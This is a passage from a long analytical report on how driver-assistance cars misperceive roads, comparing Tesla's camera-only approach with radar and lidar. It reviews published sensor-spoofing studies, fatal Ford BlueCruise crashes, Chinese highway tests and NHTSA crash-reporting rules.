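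Waymo's mileage, which the company presents as proof, shows only that its combination of sensors works. The company has not run a comparable fleet on cameras alone, so it has no figure for how much worse that fleet would have done. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, was more careful in 2025, saying that a lack of comparable safety metrics made it impossible to compare Waymo statistically with another system (Mathews, 2025, *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model*).

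Thirumalai also showed video that is better evidence for lidar. In one scene, lidar detected people about to jump into the road whom the cameras had missed. In another, it detected a woman about to step around a stopped bus. The robotaxi stopped or steered clear both times. Waymo chose the clips, and its cameras and software differ from Tesla's, but lidar can evidently detect a person whom good cameras have missed.

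Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, argues more generally that "weak sensing" reaches a safety ceiling long before a system drives better than people can, according to Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*, which quotes Electrek. Dolgov and Elluswamy disagree about what causes the remaining errors. Elluswamy expects more training to reduce them, which it will if most come from misinterpreted images. If most occur because the images lack the necessary information, training will stop helping, and only another sensor or a slower speed will reduce them further.

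Sterling Anderson, who ran Autopilot in 2015 and 2016, is now chief product officer at General Motors. In October 2026 he told The Verge that physics guarantees camera-only systems will fail in some situations, and that radar is too cheap to be worth removing, according to IT之家's *通用汽车自动驾驶保留雷达，高管称纯视觉是无视物理规律* (2026). General Motors plans to put all three kinds of sensor in a 2028 Cadillac, so Anderson has a product to promote. The Autopilot he ran had radar but still missed the truck at Williston.

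Anderson and Scaringe both mention that lidar also helps engineers train the camera software. A network that estimates distance from pictures learns faster when lidar supplies the correct distances. Scaringe also describes the extra sensors as a quick, cheap way to cover the cameras' weaknesses until cameras become meaningfully better, so he leaves open the possibility that cameras might eventually be enough.

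InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic* summarises a Washington Post investigation in which nearly a dozen former employees, test drivers, safety officials and other experts described an increase in crashes and near misses after Tesla removed radar. Some engineers had tried to change Musk's mind. These people were well placed to know, but the former employees spoke anonymously and the article gives no counts, so the size of the increase is unknown.

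### Trucks, phantom braking and fog

The cars that drove under trailers at Williston and Delray Beach both had a forward radar. It probably did not help because radar measures how fast an object moves towards or away from the car, and a truck crossing at a right angle does neither. At Williston the trailer approached the car at 74 mph only because of the car's own speed, as did every signpost beside the road. Software that discounts stationary echoes will tend to discount such a trailer too, especially one with a wide gap underneath, which can resemble an overhead sign.

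Radar did not prevent these crashes, but it might still be useful against crossing trucks. Tesla had designed its system for vehicles travelling ahead in the same lane, and a higher-resolution radar might have distinguished the trailer from a sign. Lidar would have had a better chance, since it measures a surface across the lane whether or not it is moving. A lidar range of 150 metres would have covered the 91 metres the car needed to stop. Removing radar did not solve the problem, as the 2023 crash in Warrenton involved a Model Y that used only cameras.

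The phantom braking complaints do not fit well with Musk's argument. If contention between sensors caused much of the false braking, removing radar should have reduced it, but complaints began to rise some months later. This does not prove that removing radar caused the rise. Complaints later fell to a handful without Tesla bringing radar back, so relying on cameras alone does not necessarily cause frequent phantom braking. The false braking in early cars may have been due more to immature software than to the missing radar.

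The crashes in glare and fog are the best argument for radar. In several of them, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Engineers designed car radar to follow a moving vehicle ahead, and sun glare doesn't affect it. In fog that hides everything beyond 60 metres, a radar that detects a slower vehicle at 150 metres gives the car two and a half times the distance to slow down.

However, these crashes cannot be used to compare cars with and without radar. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* reported that FSD stopped using radar with version 9 in 2021. Even cars that still had the hardware were therefore driving on cameras. A pedestrian also reflects radio waves far more weakly than a car does, so it is less certain that radar would have prevented the fatal pedestrian crash in Arizona. Tesla's unpublished "Radar Saves Us" document may contain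 a direct comparison of driving with and without radar.

For most of the staged tests and everyday misreadings, the physics gives a fairly clear answer.

| Failure | Would radar have helped? | Would lidar have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Tape on a speed limit sign | No | No |
| Stickers read as a lane line | Only by registering oncoming cars | Only by registering kerbs or oncoming cars |
| Projected pedestrian | The car had radar and braked anyway | Yes, by registering no body |
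| Painted foam wall | Doubtful, because foam reflects radio waves weakly | Yes |
| Low moon read as a traffic light | Hardly | Probably, by registering no object there |
| Wrong colour read from a traffic light | No | No |

Waymo also uses detailed maps, which could help with the speed limit sign, and finds them especially useful in poor visibility. A map cannot show the current colour of a traffic light, so a car has to get that from its cameras or from a signal transmitted by the light.

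### Researchers have misled the other sensors too

Yan and colleagues tested a Model S with HW1 in 2016. They put a cart of equipment a few metres in front of the stationary car, which displayed the cart as a vehicle. When they transmitted interference, the vehicle vanished from the display, and it came back when they stopped. This happened every time, with Autopilot on or off. They had much less success creating false radar readings, and could only change the displayed distance.

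The ultrasonic sensors were easier to mislead. Interference made the car ignore obstacles and hit them while parking itself, and false echoes made it display an obstacle that was not there. In a laboratory, the researchers also shone strong light at a camera, apparently not the Tesla's own. The light whited out the picture and in one test permanently damaged the camera's sensor.

Tesla replied that nobody could reproduce the attacks outside the laboratory, according to Sophos (2016). Nassi and colleagues later objected that the equipment had to be at a specific distance from the target, which is impractical with a moving car. They were promoting their own projector method as a simpler alternative, but their objection is sound for the radar test, in which neither the car nor the cart moved. It is weaker for the ultrasonic tests, because a car parks slowly and close to other objects. Newer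 Teslas use neither sensor, so these results now matter more for other makes.

In June 2019 the Israeli security company Regulus Cyber reported that it had caused a Model 3's satellite positioning to give a false location. The car was using Navigate on Autopilot, a feature that takes highway exits, and was 3 miles (5 kilometres) from its planned exit. It slowed abruptly, signalled and turned off the main road as if the exit were 500 feet (150 metres) away. The driver took over at once but could not keep the car on the road, according to Help Net Security's *Research shows Tesla Model 3 and Model S are vulnerable*.

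Regulus had to mount an antenna on the car's roof, which most owners would notice. Tesla called the report a "for-profit company's attempt to use Tesla's name to mislead the public" and said it had no safety concerns about the claims. An Ars Technica article reproduced in RNT Foundation's *Spoofing a Tesla* judged the hack plausible but its implications "wildly overstated". That is a fair verdict on one staged drive that ended without a crash. But the effects on the Model 3 went beyond what Tesla had said was possible. Responding earlier to Regulus's Model S research, Tesla had told the company that false positions would at most adjust the suspension or misdirect someone driving manually.

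The test is also relevant to the proposal to check doubtful signs and lane lines against a map, because that check works only if the car knows where it is. A false position is most dangerous when the car acts on it directly, as the Model 3 did. If the software used the map only to reject implausible signs, a false position could make it accept an altered sign or reject a real one, but would not by itself send the car off the road.

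Researchers have misled lidar on other vehicles. In controlled experiments, *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used reflections to make a lidar detect nonexistent obstacles and miss real ones. It also showed that these errors could cause hazardous manoeuvres in Autoware, a publicly available self-driving system. Glass buildings and polished vehicles also reflect laser light, so milder versions of the error could occur by accident. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes an attack on the way a self-driving car uses lidar to locate itself. Neither study involved a Tesla or a car in ordinary traffic.

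Whether an attack on the lidar causes a crash depends on the rest of the system. *SoK* (2025), an overview of attacks on vehicle sensors, concludes that hiding an object from the lidar hides it from the car only if the car relies mainly on lidar when combining sensor data. If the car brakes whenever either the camera or the lidar detects an obstacle, an attacker who wants to hide one has to hide it from both sensors at once. However, it becomes easier to make the car brake for nothing, because a false detection by either sensor is enough.

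## Do the same failures occur in newer Teslas and in other makes?

Some of the same failures occur in newer Teslas and in other makes, although few researchers have repeated a published test on a newer car. A team at the University of California, Irvine, tried known methods of altering signs on four recent production models, and nearly all the methods failed. Another team then got cars from two makes to register invented signs on almost every drive. In ordinary traffic, Fords with a camera and radar have hit stationary vehicles at highway speed, much as Teslas have. In a Chinese test of 36 models, the cars failed about three-quarters of the highway runs.

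### How far the tests reach newer Teslas

Among the staged tests described above, only Kyle Paul's painted wall has a published result for HW4, and that car stopped. Nobody appears to have repeated the lane-sticker test on anything newer than the HW2.5 Model S that Keen Security Lab used, so that result may well be out of date. The Ben-Gurion researchers tested HW2.5 with a projected pedestrian and HW3 with a stop sign in an advertisement, so their results can't be used to compare the two generations. McAfee's 2020 retest used a newer Mobileye camera, but Teslas no longer used Mobileye cameras by then.

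Newer Teslas do well in standard tests. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Tesla Model Y Is the First Vehicle*, a later-release 2026 Model Y was the first vehicle to pass the driver-assistance tests that the agency recently added to its New Car Assessment Program, which rates new cars for buyers. Manufacturers know such tests in advance, and the tests include no altered signs or painted walls. A pass is therefore good evidence of how a car handles the tested situations, but weak evidence of how it handles unusual ones. The result also does not show that rival cars would have failed.

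Some failures in ordinary traffic involve recent equipment. The car that tried to cross the tracks in front of a train in August 2026 was running FSD 14.3.7, then the newest release for HW4. NHTSA's investigation of crashes in poor visibility covers model years up to 2026, although that does not mean cars from every year have crashed.

### Thirty combinations and two successes

Researchers had mostly tested altered signs on academic sign-reading networks that they could download and inspect. Ningfei Wang, then a doctoral student at UC Irvine, led a team that tested them on cars sold to the public. UC Irvine (2025) announced the findings in March, and the team presented them at NDSS, an academic computer security conference.

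The researchers took three methods from earlier papers and tried them on four recent production car models. They had no access to the cars' software, so these were transfer tests, like McAfee's tests of its first stickers. They tested 30 combinations of method, car and sign function (such as recognising stop signs), three times each.

Two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) succeeded, both against the stop sign function of the same car. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6%. This is the broadest published test of altered signs on production cars, and it suggests that readers of the earlier papers would have greatly overestimated how many cars the methods could mislead.

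The 6.67% is an average over 30 combinations, two of which worked reliably while the other 28 did not succeed. It therefore does not mean that an altered sign has a 1 in 15 chance of misleading any given car. The average understates the danger from these methods for an owner of the vulnerable car and overstates it for an owner of one of the other three. The overall risk on the road would depend on how many people drive the vulnerable model, which cannot be determined from the study.

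Wang said in the university's announcement that such stickers are cheap and easy to make, but according to his team's results, most of them would have no effect on most of the cars. The low cost matters mainly for the one stop sign function that did fail, because its manufacturer cannot assume that the expense will deter attackers.

The tests took place in daylight, when a camera usually gets its clearest view of a sign, and at low speed, which gives the software more time to read it. The cars might have done worse at night or on a fast road. Three runs are enough to reveal an alteration that works nearly every time, but they could easily miss one that works occasionally, and an occasional failure could still matter at a busy junction.

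The published results do not name the cars. This protects owners while a manufacturer works on a remedy, but it also prevents anyone outside the team from knowing whether the vulnerable car was a Tesla or whether a later update has fixed it. The study is therefore evidence about production cars in general and cannot show how Tesla compares with other makes.

It also covers only methods that were already public, so a car that resists these three old methods may still be vulnerable to a newer one, or to something as simple as McAfee's piece of tape.

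### Why a remembered sign is hard to hide

The researchers identified one likely reason for the low success rate, a feature they call spatial memorisation. Many commercial systems remember a detected sign until the car has passed its location.

This is useful in ordinary driving because a lorry may block the camera's view of a stop sign for a second or two, or a roadside sign may leave the picture before the car reaches the junction. In both cases, the driver still needs the system to keep track of the sign. It makes sense to drop a van after a few missed frames because it can drive away, but that reason doesn't apply to a stop sign.

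The researchers illustrate the effect of this memory with a hypothetical alteration that works in 50% of camera frames. If it is meant to hide a real sign, the system still detects the sign in the other half of the frames. One detection is enough for the car to store the sign, so the attempt to hide it has a success rate of 0%. If the alteration is meant to make the car register a sign that is not there, one false detection is enough, and the success rate is 100%.

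An alteration that never affects the car can therefore get the same laboratory score as one that always does. Earlier papers that counted successful frames could have overstated how well their methods hid signs and understated how well they made the system detect signs that weren't there. When the researchers rescored existing methods with measures that account for the memory, some results contradicted claims in the original papers.

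This is a reasonable trade for safety, since missing a real stop sign is usually worse than stopping for a false one. But a memory also prolongs mistakes, because a false sign stays in force until the car has passed it. A billboard that looks like a stop sign from one angle might otherwise mislead the system for only a few frames.

The Model X that stopped for a half-second stop sign in an advertisement may have stored the sign in memory, since the sign had left the screen long before the car came to rest. The Ben-Gurion researchers did not test this explanation. As with flashed images, engineers could reduce the problem by requiring a longer series of detections before the system stores a sign.

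Spatial memorisation cannot account for all 28 failures, because it makes it harder to hide a real sign but easier to pass off a fake one. Any fake sign that failed must have failed for another reason. The simplest explanation is that the software did not classify the image as a sign, since the people who designed the image had never seen that software.

Other parts of a driving system can also cancel out errors in a detector. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites research in which alterations made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time, yet could still have no effect once tracking, planning and control were also running. The paper argues for testing the whole system on real hardware. The Irvine team moved towards this by testing complete cars, and its result shows why failure rates measured in a laboratory are a poor guide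 to what a car will do.

### Invented signs on two more production cars

Later in 2025, Ma, Wang and colleagues tested invented signs on cars from two unnamed leading makes and got a very different result, reported in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025). The signs were images designed to make the cars register either a 5 km/h (3 mph) speed limit or a "Children Crossing" warning.

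The researchers drove each car past the image ten times per scenario on a sunny afternoon. The image stood either in front of the car or off to the side, and an observer in the back seat watched the displays. The displays showed the false sign on 97% of all drives. The team cleared the system's memory between runs so that one false detection could not count as several successes.

The 97% and the 6.67% are compatible. The 97% comes from the later test, which used a new method on two cars and included only invented signs, an attack that spatial memorisation makes easier. The 6.67% is the Irvine average over several functions of four cars, most of which resisted older methods. Together they suggest that an arbitrary production car is hard to mislead, but that one particular method can mislead the sign function of some cars almost every time.

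The two studies also share researchers, including Wang, so the second is not an independent check on the first. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that results from two systems and two types of sign may not apply to other cars, and that they do not understand why their images work so well across different systems. Without an explanation, there is no good basis for predicting which other makes the images would work on, so a manufacturer would have to test its own cars.

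A drive counted as a success if the sign appeared on a display, so the road tests do not show whether either car would have slowed down. These appear to be the only published tests of altered or invented signs on production cars since the Irvine study.

### Two Fords that did not brake

Driver assistance systems in several makes of car have failed to detect other vehicles, and people have died as a result. Misread signs have caused little recorded harm. The most detailed evidence outside Tesla concerns BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways. It uses a forward camera and radar, the sensor that Tesla removed.

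The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two night-time crashes, each involving a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E. On 24 February 2024, in San Antonio, Texas, a car ahead of the Ford changed lanes quickly to avoid a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane. The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) and killed its driver. On 3 March, on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, another car swerved around two stationary cars moments before the second Ford hit them at 72.4 mph (117 km/h), killing both of their drivers. Neither the Fords nor their drivers braked or steered away.

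The Philadelphia car's records show that its camera system did not detect a threat in the last two seconds before the crash. The software that combined camera and radar data registered the first stationary car 0.4 seconds before impact, probably from the radar alone, but its confidence was too low to trigger emergency braking. In the last 0.2 seconds the system requested a collision warning, but investigators could not tell whether the driver received it. The sequence closely resembles that of the Culver City crash, in which a Tesla registered a parked fire truck only about half a second before hitting it.

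Ford had also designed its cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at such speeds. The NTSB puts the cut-off at 65 mph (105 km/h), while NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) puts it at 62 mph (100 km/h). Ford did this to avoid phantom braking, because the sensors are more likely to mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped vehicle at long range.

The two fatal crashes therefore involved more than perception. Even if the camera had recognised the stopped cars in good time, cruise control would not have slowed for them. Only emergency braking could have acted, and it required a high-confidence detection, which the system never made. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current camera and radar systems to reach that confidence in such conditions. The owner's manual warned that the car might not detect vehicles without tail lights at night, but it did not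 specifically say that cruise control would ignore stationary vehicles above the cut-off.

The drivers played a large part in both crashes. The San Antonio driver was probably looking at the navigation system. The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol, probably using a phone, and travelling about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. NTSB (2026) concluded that overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes, as it had in its Tesla investigations. For San Antonio, it also listed the system's inability "to detect and respond to the stationary vehicle ahead" as a contributing factor.

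Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to the CNN report carried by the broadcaster KVIA. This is consistent with the NTSB's account but does not answer the criticism of the design, because a car designed to ignore stationary vehicles at high speed can do so with every part working.

NHTSA has been investigating BlueCruise since April 2024 and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in January 2025. The case covers an estimated 129,222 Mustang Mach-E cars from model years 2021 to 2024. The agency had found four more frontal collisions with a stopped or slow vehicle or another stationary object, two of them involving other Ford models with a hands-on system. It had also received 2,004 non-crash reports, which showed a pattern of owners saying that cruise control had failed to respond to a stopped or slow vehicle,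 so that they had to brake hard or emergency braking activated. No outcome of the analysis appears to be public as of early December 2026.

Both crashed cars were running BlueCruise 1.0, the newest version at the time, and the NTSB did not test current systems. A new US standard will require better performance from most new cars by September 2029. Emergency braking will have to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, and at least activate at speeds up to 90 mph (145 km/h), including at night.

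Even braking too late to avoid a crash could greatly reduce the risk of serious or fatal injury. The NTSB calculates that if a car could stop just in time from 62 mph, the same car travelling at 74 mph and braking from the same point would hit the vehicle at about 39 mph (63 km/h). Citing a study of earlier crashes, it puts the risk of serious or fatal injury at about 76% for an impact at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph.

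Crash totals cannot show whether Fords miss stationary vehicles more or less often than Teslas do. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes involving Level 2 systems to NHTSA, about 85% of the total, while Ford reported 35. Most of Tesla's reports came from data its cars transmitted. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum and of the Philadelphia crash from the NTSB's investigators, so it probably did not learn of some others.

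### Thirty-six models on a Chinese highway

A direct comparison requires cars of different makes to face the same scene. The Chinese car platform Dongchedi attempted this in July 2025. It closed a real highway and ran 36 models through six hazards, with other vehicles driving nearby in most of them. Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) describes the scenarios:

- the vehicle ahead darts aside and reveals a stopped car
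- a construction zone blocks the lane at short notice
- at night, a truck parked beside a construction zone sticks out into the lane
- at night, an unlit car stands across two lanes
- a vehicle joining the highway cuts across into the car's lane
- a boar runs across the road

The first scenario resembles the crashes in San Antonio and Culver City. Not every car attempted all six scenarios, partly because of damage and partly because Dongchedi entered only each brand's best performer in some of the harder ones. ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi’s ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025) counts 183 runs, of which the cars passed 44, or 24%. The "216 crashes" in Electrek's headline is 36 cars multiplied by six scenarios, a total that would require every car to have attempted and failed every test.

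The two cars that did best, with five passes out of six each, were a 2023 Tesla Model 3 and a 2023 Tesla Model X, according to ChinaEVHome's *Tesla Responds to Dongchedi Test* (2025). Several Chinese brands had no model with more than three passes. The Model X drove into a well-marked construction zone, and the Model 3 hit the boar, which only the Model X avoided. Electrek assumes both cars had the same system, but they may have differed, because Tesla was introducing HW4 in 2023 and the published accounts don't give either car's hardware generation or software version.

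Dongchedi then tested 26 cars in nine city scenarios, and they passed 103 of 233 runs, or 44%. Electrek's *Tesla tops 2nd Chinese self-driving test, with deadly results from some brands* reports that Tesla again did well but had some problems. *Chinese Car Media Organizes ADAS Test, Triggering Safety Debate and Industry Response* (Luo, 2025) reports that the Model X passed eight scenarios and the Model 3 five. The Model 3 had shared first place on the highway, but in the city it did worse than an inexpensive electric Toyota, which passed seven. When a child-sized hazard ran into the road, 58% of the cars stopped safely.

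A car can detect a hazard and still fail the run. The Model 3 recognised the boar but did not slow down fast enough. A Xiaomi SU7 began to brake for the stopped car, eased off and braked again too late. Many cars swerved towards occupied lanes before braking. They may have missed the neighbouring vehicles, or detected them and planned badly.

The results are also weak evidence in the dispute over sensors. The camera-only Teslas came first, and a Leapmotor C10 with lidar drove into the back of a truck at night. But Tesla had more experience with driver assistance than most of its rivals, and good software can compensate for fewer sensors in many scenes. None of the runs took place in heavy rain or fog, where adding radar to cameras helps most.

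Each car attempted each scenario only once, which makes the ranking unreliable. For example, the Chinese brand Aito's most advanced model, the M9, passed three of six tests, the M8 passed one of six, and the cheaper M7 passed two of five. The M7 passed the test with the protruding truck, which the M9 failed. Unless the cheaper car is better at detecting trucks, chance probably decided some of these runs.

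Some bloggers also said that speeds and following distances had differed between cars, and others suspected that people had interfered in some runs or blocked sensors. Dongchedi replied that it had tested every car under standardised conditions and that the results applied only to these scenarios. Electrek reports that the test driver often thought the cars were following too closely. If each system set its own following distance, the distance is part of its performance, but if the testers set it, some cars had less time to react than others. Publishing the speed and distance for every run would largely settle the matter.

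The complaint that the scenarios were too extreme is less convincing, because people have died in crashes much like the first one. Elon Musk welcomed Tesla's "top results", which do suggest that Tesla was ahead of most rivals in China in these scenarios. The high failure rate among the other makes is a more dependable finding, because a few runs going differently would not have made 44 passes out of 183 a good result.

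### Where a newer version has faced the same test

Most of these results still apply only to the version tested. In the table, "none known" means no published retest was found.

| Failure | Systems tested | Result | Newer version retested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tape on a speed limit sign | Teslas with HW1 | Model X read 85 in 25 of 43 runs | A 2020 car with a newer Mobileye camera passed; none known for Tesla's own sign reading |
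| Stickers read as a lane line | Model S with HW2.5 | Car drove into the oncoming lane | None known |
| Projected or displayed image | Mobileye 630; Model X with HW2.5 and HW3 | Mobileye registered false signs; Tesla slowed for a pedestrian and stopped for a stop sign | HW3 with the stop sign; none known for HW4 |
| Painted wall | Model Y on Autopilot; Model Y with HW3 on FSD | Both missed the wall | Yes, a Cybertruck with HW4 stopped |
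| Signs altered by three published methods | Four recent production cars, not identified | 2 of 30 combinations succeeded | None known |
| Invented signs | Cars from two makes, not identified | False sign displayed on 97% of drives | None known |
| Flashing emergency lights | Public detectors, using footage from a Tesla and six other driver assistance systems | Confidence rose and fell with the lights | None known for the cars' own detectors |
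| Poor visibility | Teslas on FSD | Nine crashes under investigation | Tesla updated the warning function; effect unknown |
| Stationary vehicle at highway speed | Ford BlueCruise 1.0 | No braking in two fatal crashes | Not by the NTSB; NHTSA planned vehicle tests |
| Mixed highway hazards | 36 models sold in China | 44 of 183 runs passed | None known |

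## How much do demonstrations and crash records say about risk on the road?

A demonstration can prove that one version of a system can fail, but it is weak evidence of how often drivers will encounter that failure. Crash records cover ordinary traffic, but the public US records leave out the miles driven and, for nearly all Tesla crashes, the software version and the description of what happened. Tesla publishes its own crash rates, which favour FSD, but critics dispute how it calculates them. Outside research, there appears to be no documented case of anyone deliberately deceiving a production car's perception on a public road.

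### What a filmed failure proves

The risk from any kind of scene depends on how often cars encounter it, how often the system then fails, and how often the driver doesn't correct the error in time. Most demonstrations measure only how often the system fails, usually from a handful of runs.

Two invented cases show how demonstrations can mislead people about risk on the road. Suppose a fleet drives a billion miles and its cars would miss a painted wall every time, but no driver ever meets one outside a film set, so the wall causes no crashes on the road. Suppose the same cars come upon a vehicle stopped in their lane once every 10,000 miles and miss one in a hundred. That makes 1,000 misses, and if drivers correct 98% of them, 20 crashes. A video maker who filmed 20 approaches to a stopped vehicle would still have an 82% chance of recording no failure. People who saw that film and one of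 the wall would worry about the wall, although only the stopped vehicles cause crashes.

Selective publication adds to the problem. If a car fails in 5% of runs and ten video makers each try five, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them films a failure, and that clip is the one most people will see. Selection can also favour the car. Tesla illustrates its safety data for European regulators with videos of FSD avoiding collisions and driving through rain and snow, all without driver intervention. In both cases, viewers can't tell how many other recordings the makers left out.

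Because Tesla's software is closed, outsiders who find a failure can rarely establish its cause, so they can't predict which other scenes would produce it. Academic researchers often don't test a complete car. *ControlLoc* (2024), a study of attacks on the visual perception of self-driving cars, used simulation for reasons of cost and safety, and acknowledges that the attacks' full effect on commercial vehicles such as Teslas is therefore not yet understood.

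Frequent updates make each result harder to apply. If a car passes a test it failed a year earlier, Tesla may have fixed the general weakness or only trained the network on that scene, or the car may have passed by chance. Testing several new scenes of the same type could distinguish between these explanations, but repeating the same scene cannot.

A scene's rarity in ordinary traffic matters less if someone wants to cause the failure. *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) examines how common objects such as cardboard boxes and parked bicycles can make self-driving software behave badly. It acknowledges that such failures can also happen naturally, but argues that they are more serious when an attacker can trigger them repeatedly and choose the place, such as a highway ramp. This is true of what an attacker could do, but the actual risk also depends on whether anyone tries.

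### The search for a real attack

In January 2020 Nassi and colleagues wrote that attacks of this kind had "not yet been encountered in the wild". They thought the main deterrent was the risk of being identified, since earlier methods required someone to go to the scene with stickers or equipment. They expected this deterrent to weaken with projected images, which a person could show from a distance without leaving physical evidence.

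Nearly seven years later, there still appears to be no documented case. The closest recent incidents involve driverless cars and real objects. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that a man in Denver has been stopping Waymo robotaxis by pulling in front of them, surrounding them with traffic cones and throwing eggs at them. He egged Waymos seven times in October 2026, and the incidents cost the company about $2,000 in total. The cones were real and the cars correctly treated them as a barrier, so this was not a perception failure.

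The Denver case weakens the argument about identification. The man came in person, in a registered car, and the district attorney's office declined to press charges because there was no damage. He also didn't need a false image. Anyone who wants to disrupt self-driving cars has simpler methods than a projector, which may partly explain why nobody is known to have used one.

The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because a successful deception could look like an ordinary error. Tesla told Tencent Keen Security Lab in 2019 that it had never seen a customer affected by any of the lab's research. Tesla might well have noticed a break-in to a car's systems. But if stickers misled a car, its log would presumably show a detected lane line, just as it would for a worn marking, and a driver whose car braked for a flashed image would probably report phantom braking. Repeated deceptions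 at the same place would be more likely to attract attention than a single one, as the billboard that kept stopping Andy Weedman's car did.

### Why Tesla pays no bounty for altered surroundings

Tesla has rewarded outside researchers for reporting security flaws since 2014. In its full reply to the sticker research, reproduced in Packet Storm's *Researchers Trick Tesla Autopilot Into Steering Into Oncoming Traffic*, Tesla said it created the reward programme to get "this exact type of feedback". But it ruled the report ineligible for an award and repeated that a driver can override the system. Tesla took the same position on the emergency-light study in 2025.

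Tesla's written rules, *Product Security*, don't mention signs, markings or images. They limit research to the "security mechanisms" of certain software, Tesla's own control units and its energy products. An older copy of the terms, kept by the bounty directory FireBounty (2018), excludes only websites and doesn't limit research to security mechanisms. Tesla therefore seems to have turned down the sticker report on a principle that was not yet in its published terms.

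There is a good case for the principle. A bounty works best for a flaw that a programmer can find and patch, and Nassi and colleagues themselves wrote that phantoms are "definitely not bugs", because no simple change to the code would remove them. Scenes can also be altered in unlimited ways, so paying for each one would reward people for collecting variations and might encourage some to test them in traffic. Experts cited by FreightWaves also said the sticker test fell outside the accepted scope of attacks on autonomous vehicles.

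The case against excluding altered surroundings starts from Missy Cummings's point, reported in Fortune (2020), that people can interfere with a car without access to its systems. The rule therefore leaves out the part of the system that is easiest to reach. It may also discourage private reporting. Tesla promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow its guidelines, but these limit research to security mechanisms, so someone who tests altered signs may not be covered.

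Tesla is right that a misread sign differs from a security flaw in software. Its stated reason, that drivers can override the error, is less convincing. Tesla should want to hear about an error even if the driver's ability to override it makes it less dangerous. A separate scheme for perception failures found on closed roads would give researchers an incentive to report them without encouraging tests in traffic.

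### What carmakers must report

Since 2021 NHTSA has required carmakers to report certain crashes under its Standing General Order. For Level 2 systems, the order covers crashes on public roads in the United States in which the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Under the rules in force since June 2025, the crash must also have done at least one of the following:

- killed someone
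- sent someone to hospital
- set off an airbag
- struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user

The company has five days to report the crash after learning of it, even if the source is an unconfirmed press report or a lawsuit. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a May notice about renewing the order, keeps these rules. The agency expects about 3,700 Level 2 reports a year.

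The order does not cover near misses. If FSD fails to detect a stopped van and the driver brakes in time, no one has to report it, so the record leaves out most of the perception failures that drivers correct. NHTSA rejected adding near misses because of the extra work for companies.

According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a company can ask the agency to keep three fields of a crash report confidential: the version of the system, whether the car was within the conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla redacts all three on virtually every report, and the narrative on 99.9% of them. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost no narratives.

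Outsiders need the crash narrative to tell whether a system failed to detect a truck or the car skidded on a wet road, and they need the software version to check whether an update reduced a particular kind of crash. Tesla may have a commercial reason to hide how each version performs, but its large competitors evidently manage without redacting their narratives.

The public reports still give the city, month, vehicle, type of road and speed before the crash. Lambert has used these details to match some reports to fatal crashes in the local news, and *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further matches in November. A match can show that Tesla reported the system as engaged, but not that the system caused the crash.

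### How a missing denominator reverses a comparison

Companies don't have to report how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars have driven, so the number of crashes can't be turned into a rate. For example, if one maker reported 20 times as many crashes as another, those counts alone would not show whether its cars crashed more often per mile.

| | Maker A | Maker B |
|---|---|---|
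| Reported crashes | 800 | 40 |
| Miles driven with the system on | 4 billion | 100 million |
| Miles per reported crash | 5 million | 2.5 million |
| Share of its crashes the maker learns of | 100% | 50% |
| Miles per actual crash | 5 million | 1.25 million |

Maker A has far more reported crashes, but its cars go twice as far between them as Maker B's, and four times as far once the crashes that Maker B never hears about are included. This result depends on the mileage, because if Maker A's cars had driven only 1 billion miles, they would have crashed just as often per mile as Maker B's.

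Tesla is in a similar position to Maker A. It accounts for about 85% of Level 2 reports, or nearly 4,000 crashes, by Lambert's count. (The earlier total of 2,439 ran only to December 2025, and the two counts may also treat multiple reports of one crash differently.) Lambert believes that Tesla's systems have also covered more miles than any other maker's. Other makers may not hear directly of some of their crashes, as with the two Ford crashes, and NHTSA warns against assuming that the reports represent all crashes. The 85% is therefore not evidence that Tesla's driver assistance is more dangerous than its rivals'.

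NHTSA describes the order as "an early-warning mechanism" and says it isn't designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It declined to require mileage because this would change the order's focus and make reporting more work, and because it can ask for mileage when it investigates. Leaving mileage out is reasonable for finding defects, since a few similar crashes can be enough to open a case. But Tesla already publishes its mileage by quarter and type of road, so reporting an annual total would take it very little work. Most of the extra work would fall on makers whose cars send back less data.

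### Late reports and the senators' letter

On 19 August 2025 NHTSA opened AQ25002, an audit of Tesla's compliance with its crash-reporting order. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) cites about 120 reports. Many reports arrived several months or more after the crashes, and most of these late reports concerned crashes that Tesla should have reported within one or five days of learning about them. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA planned to check whether any reports were still missing.

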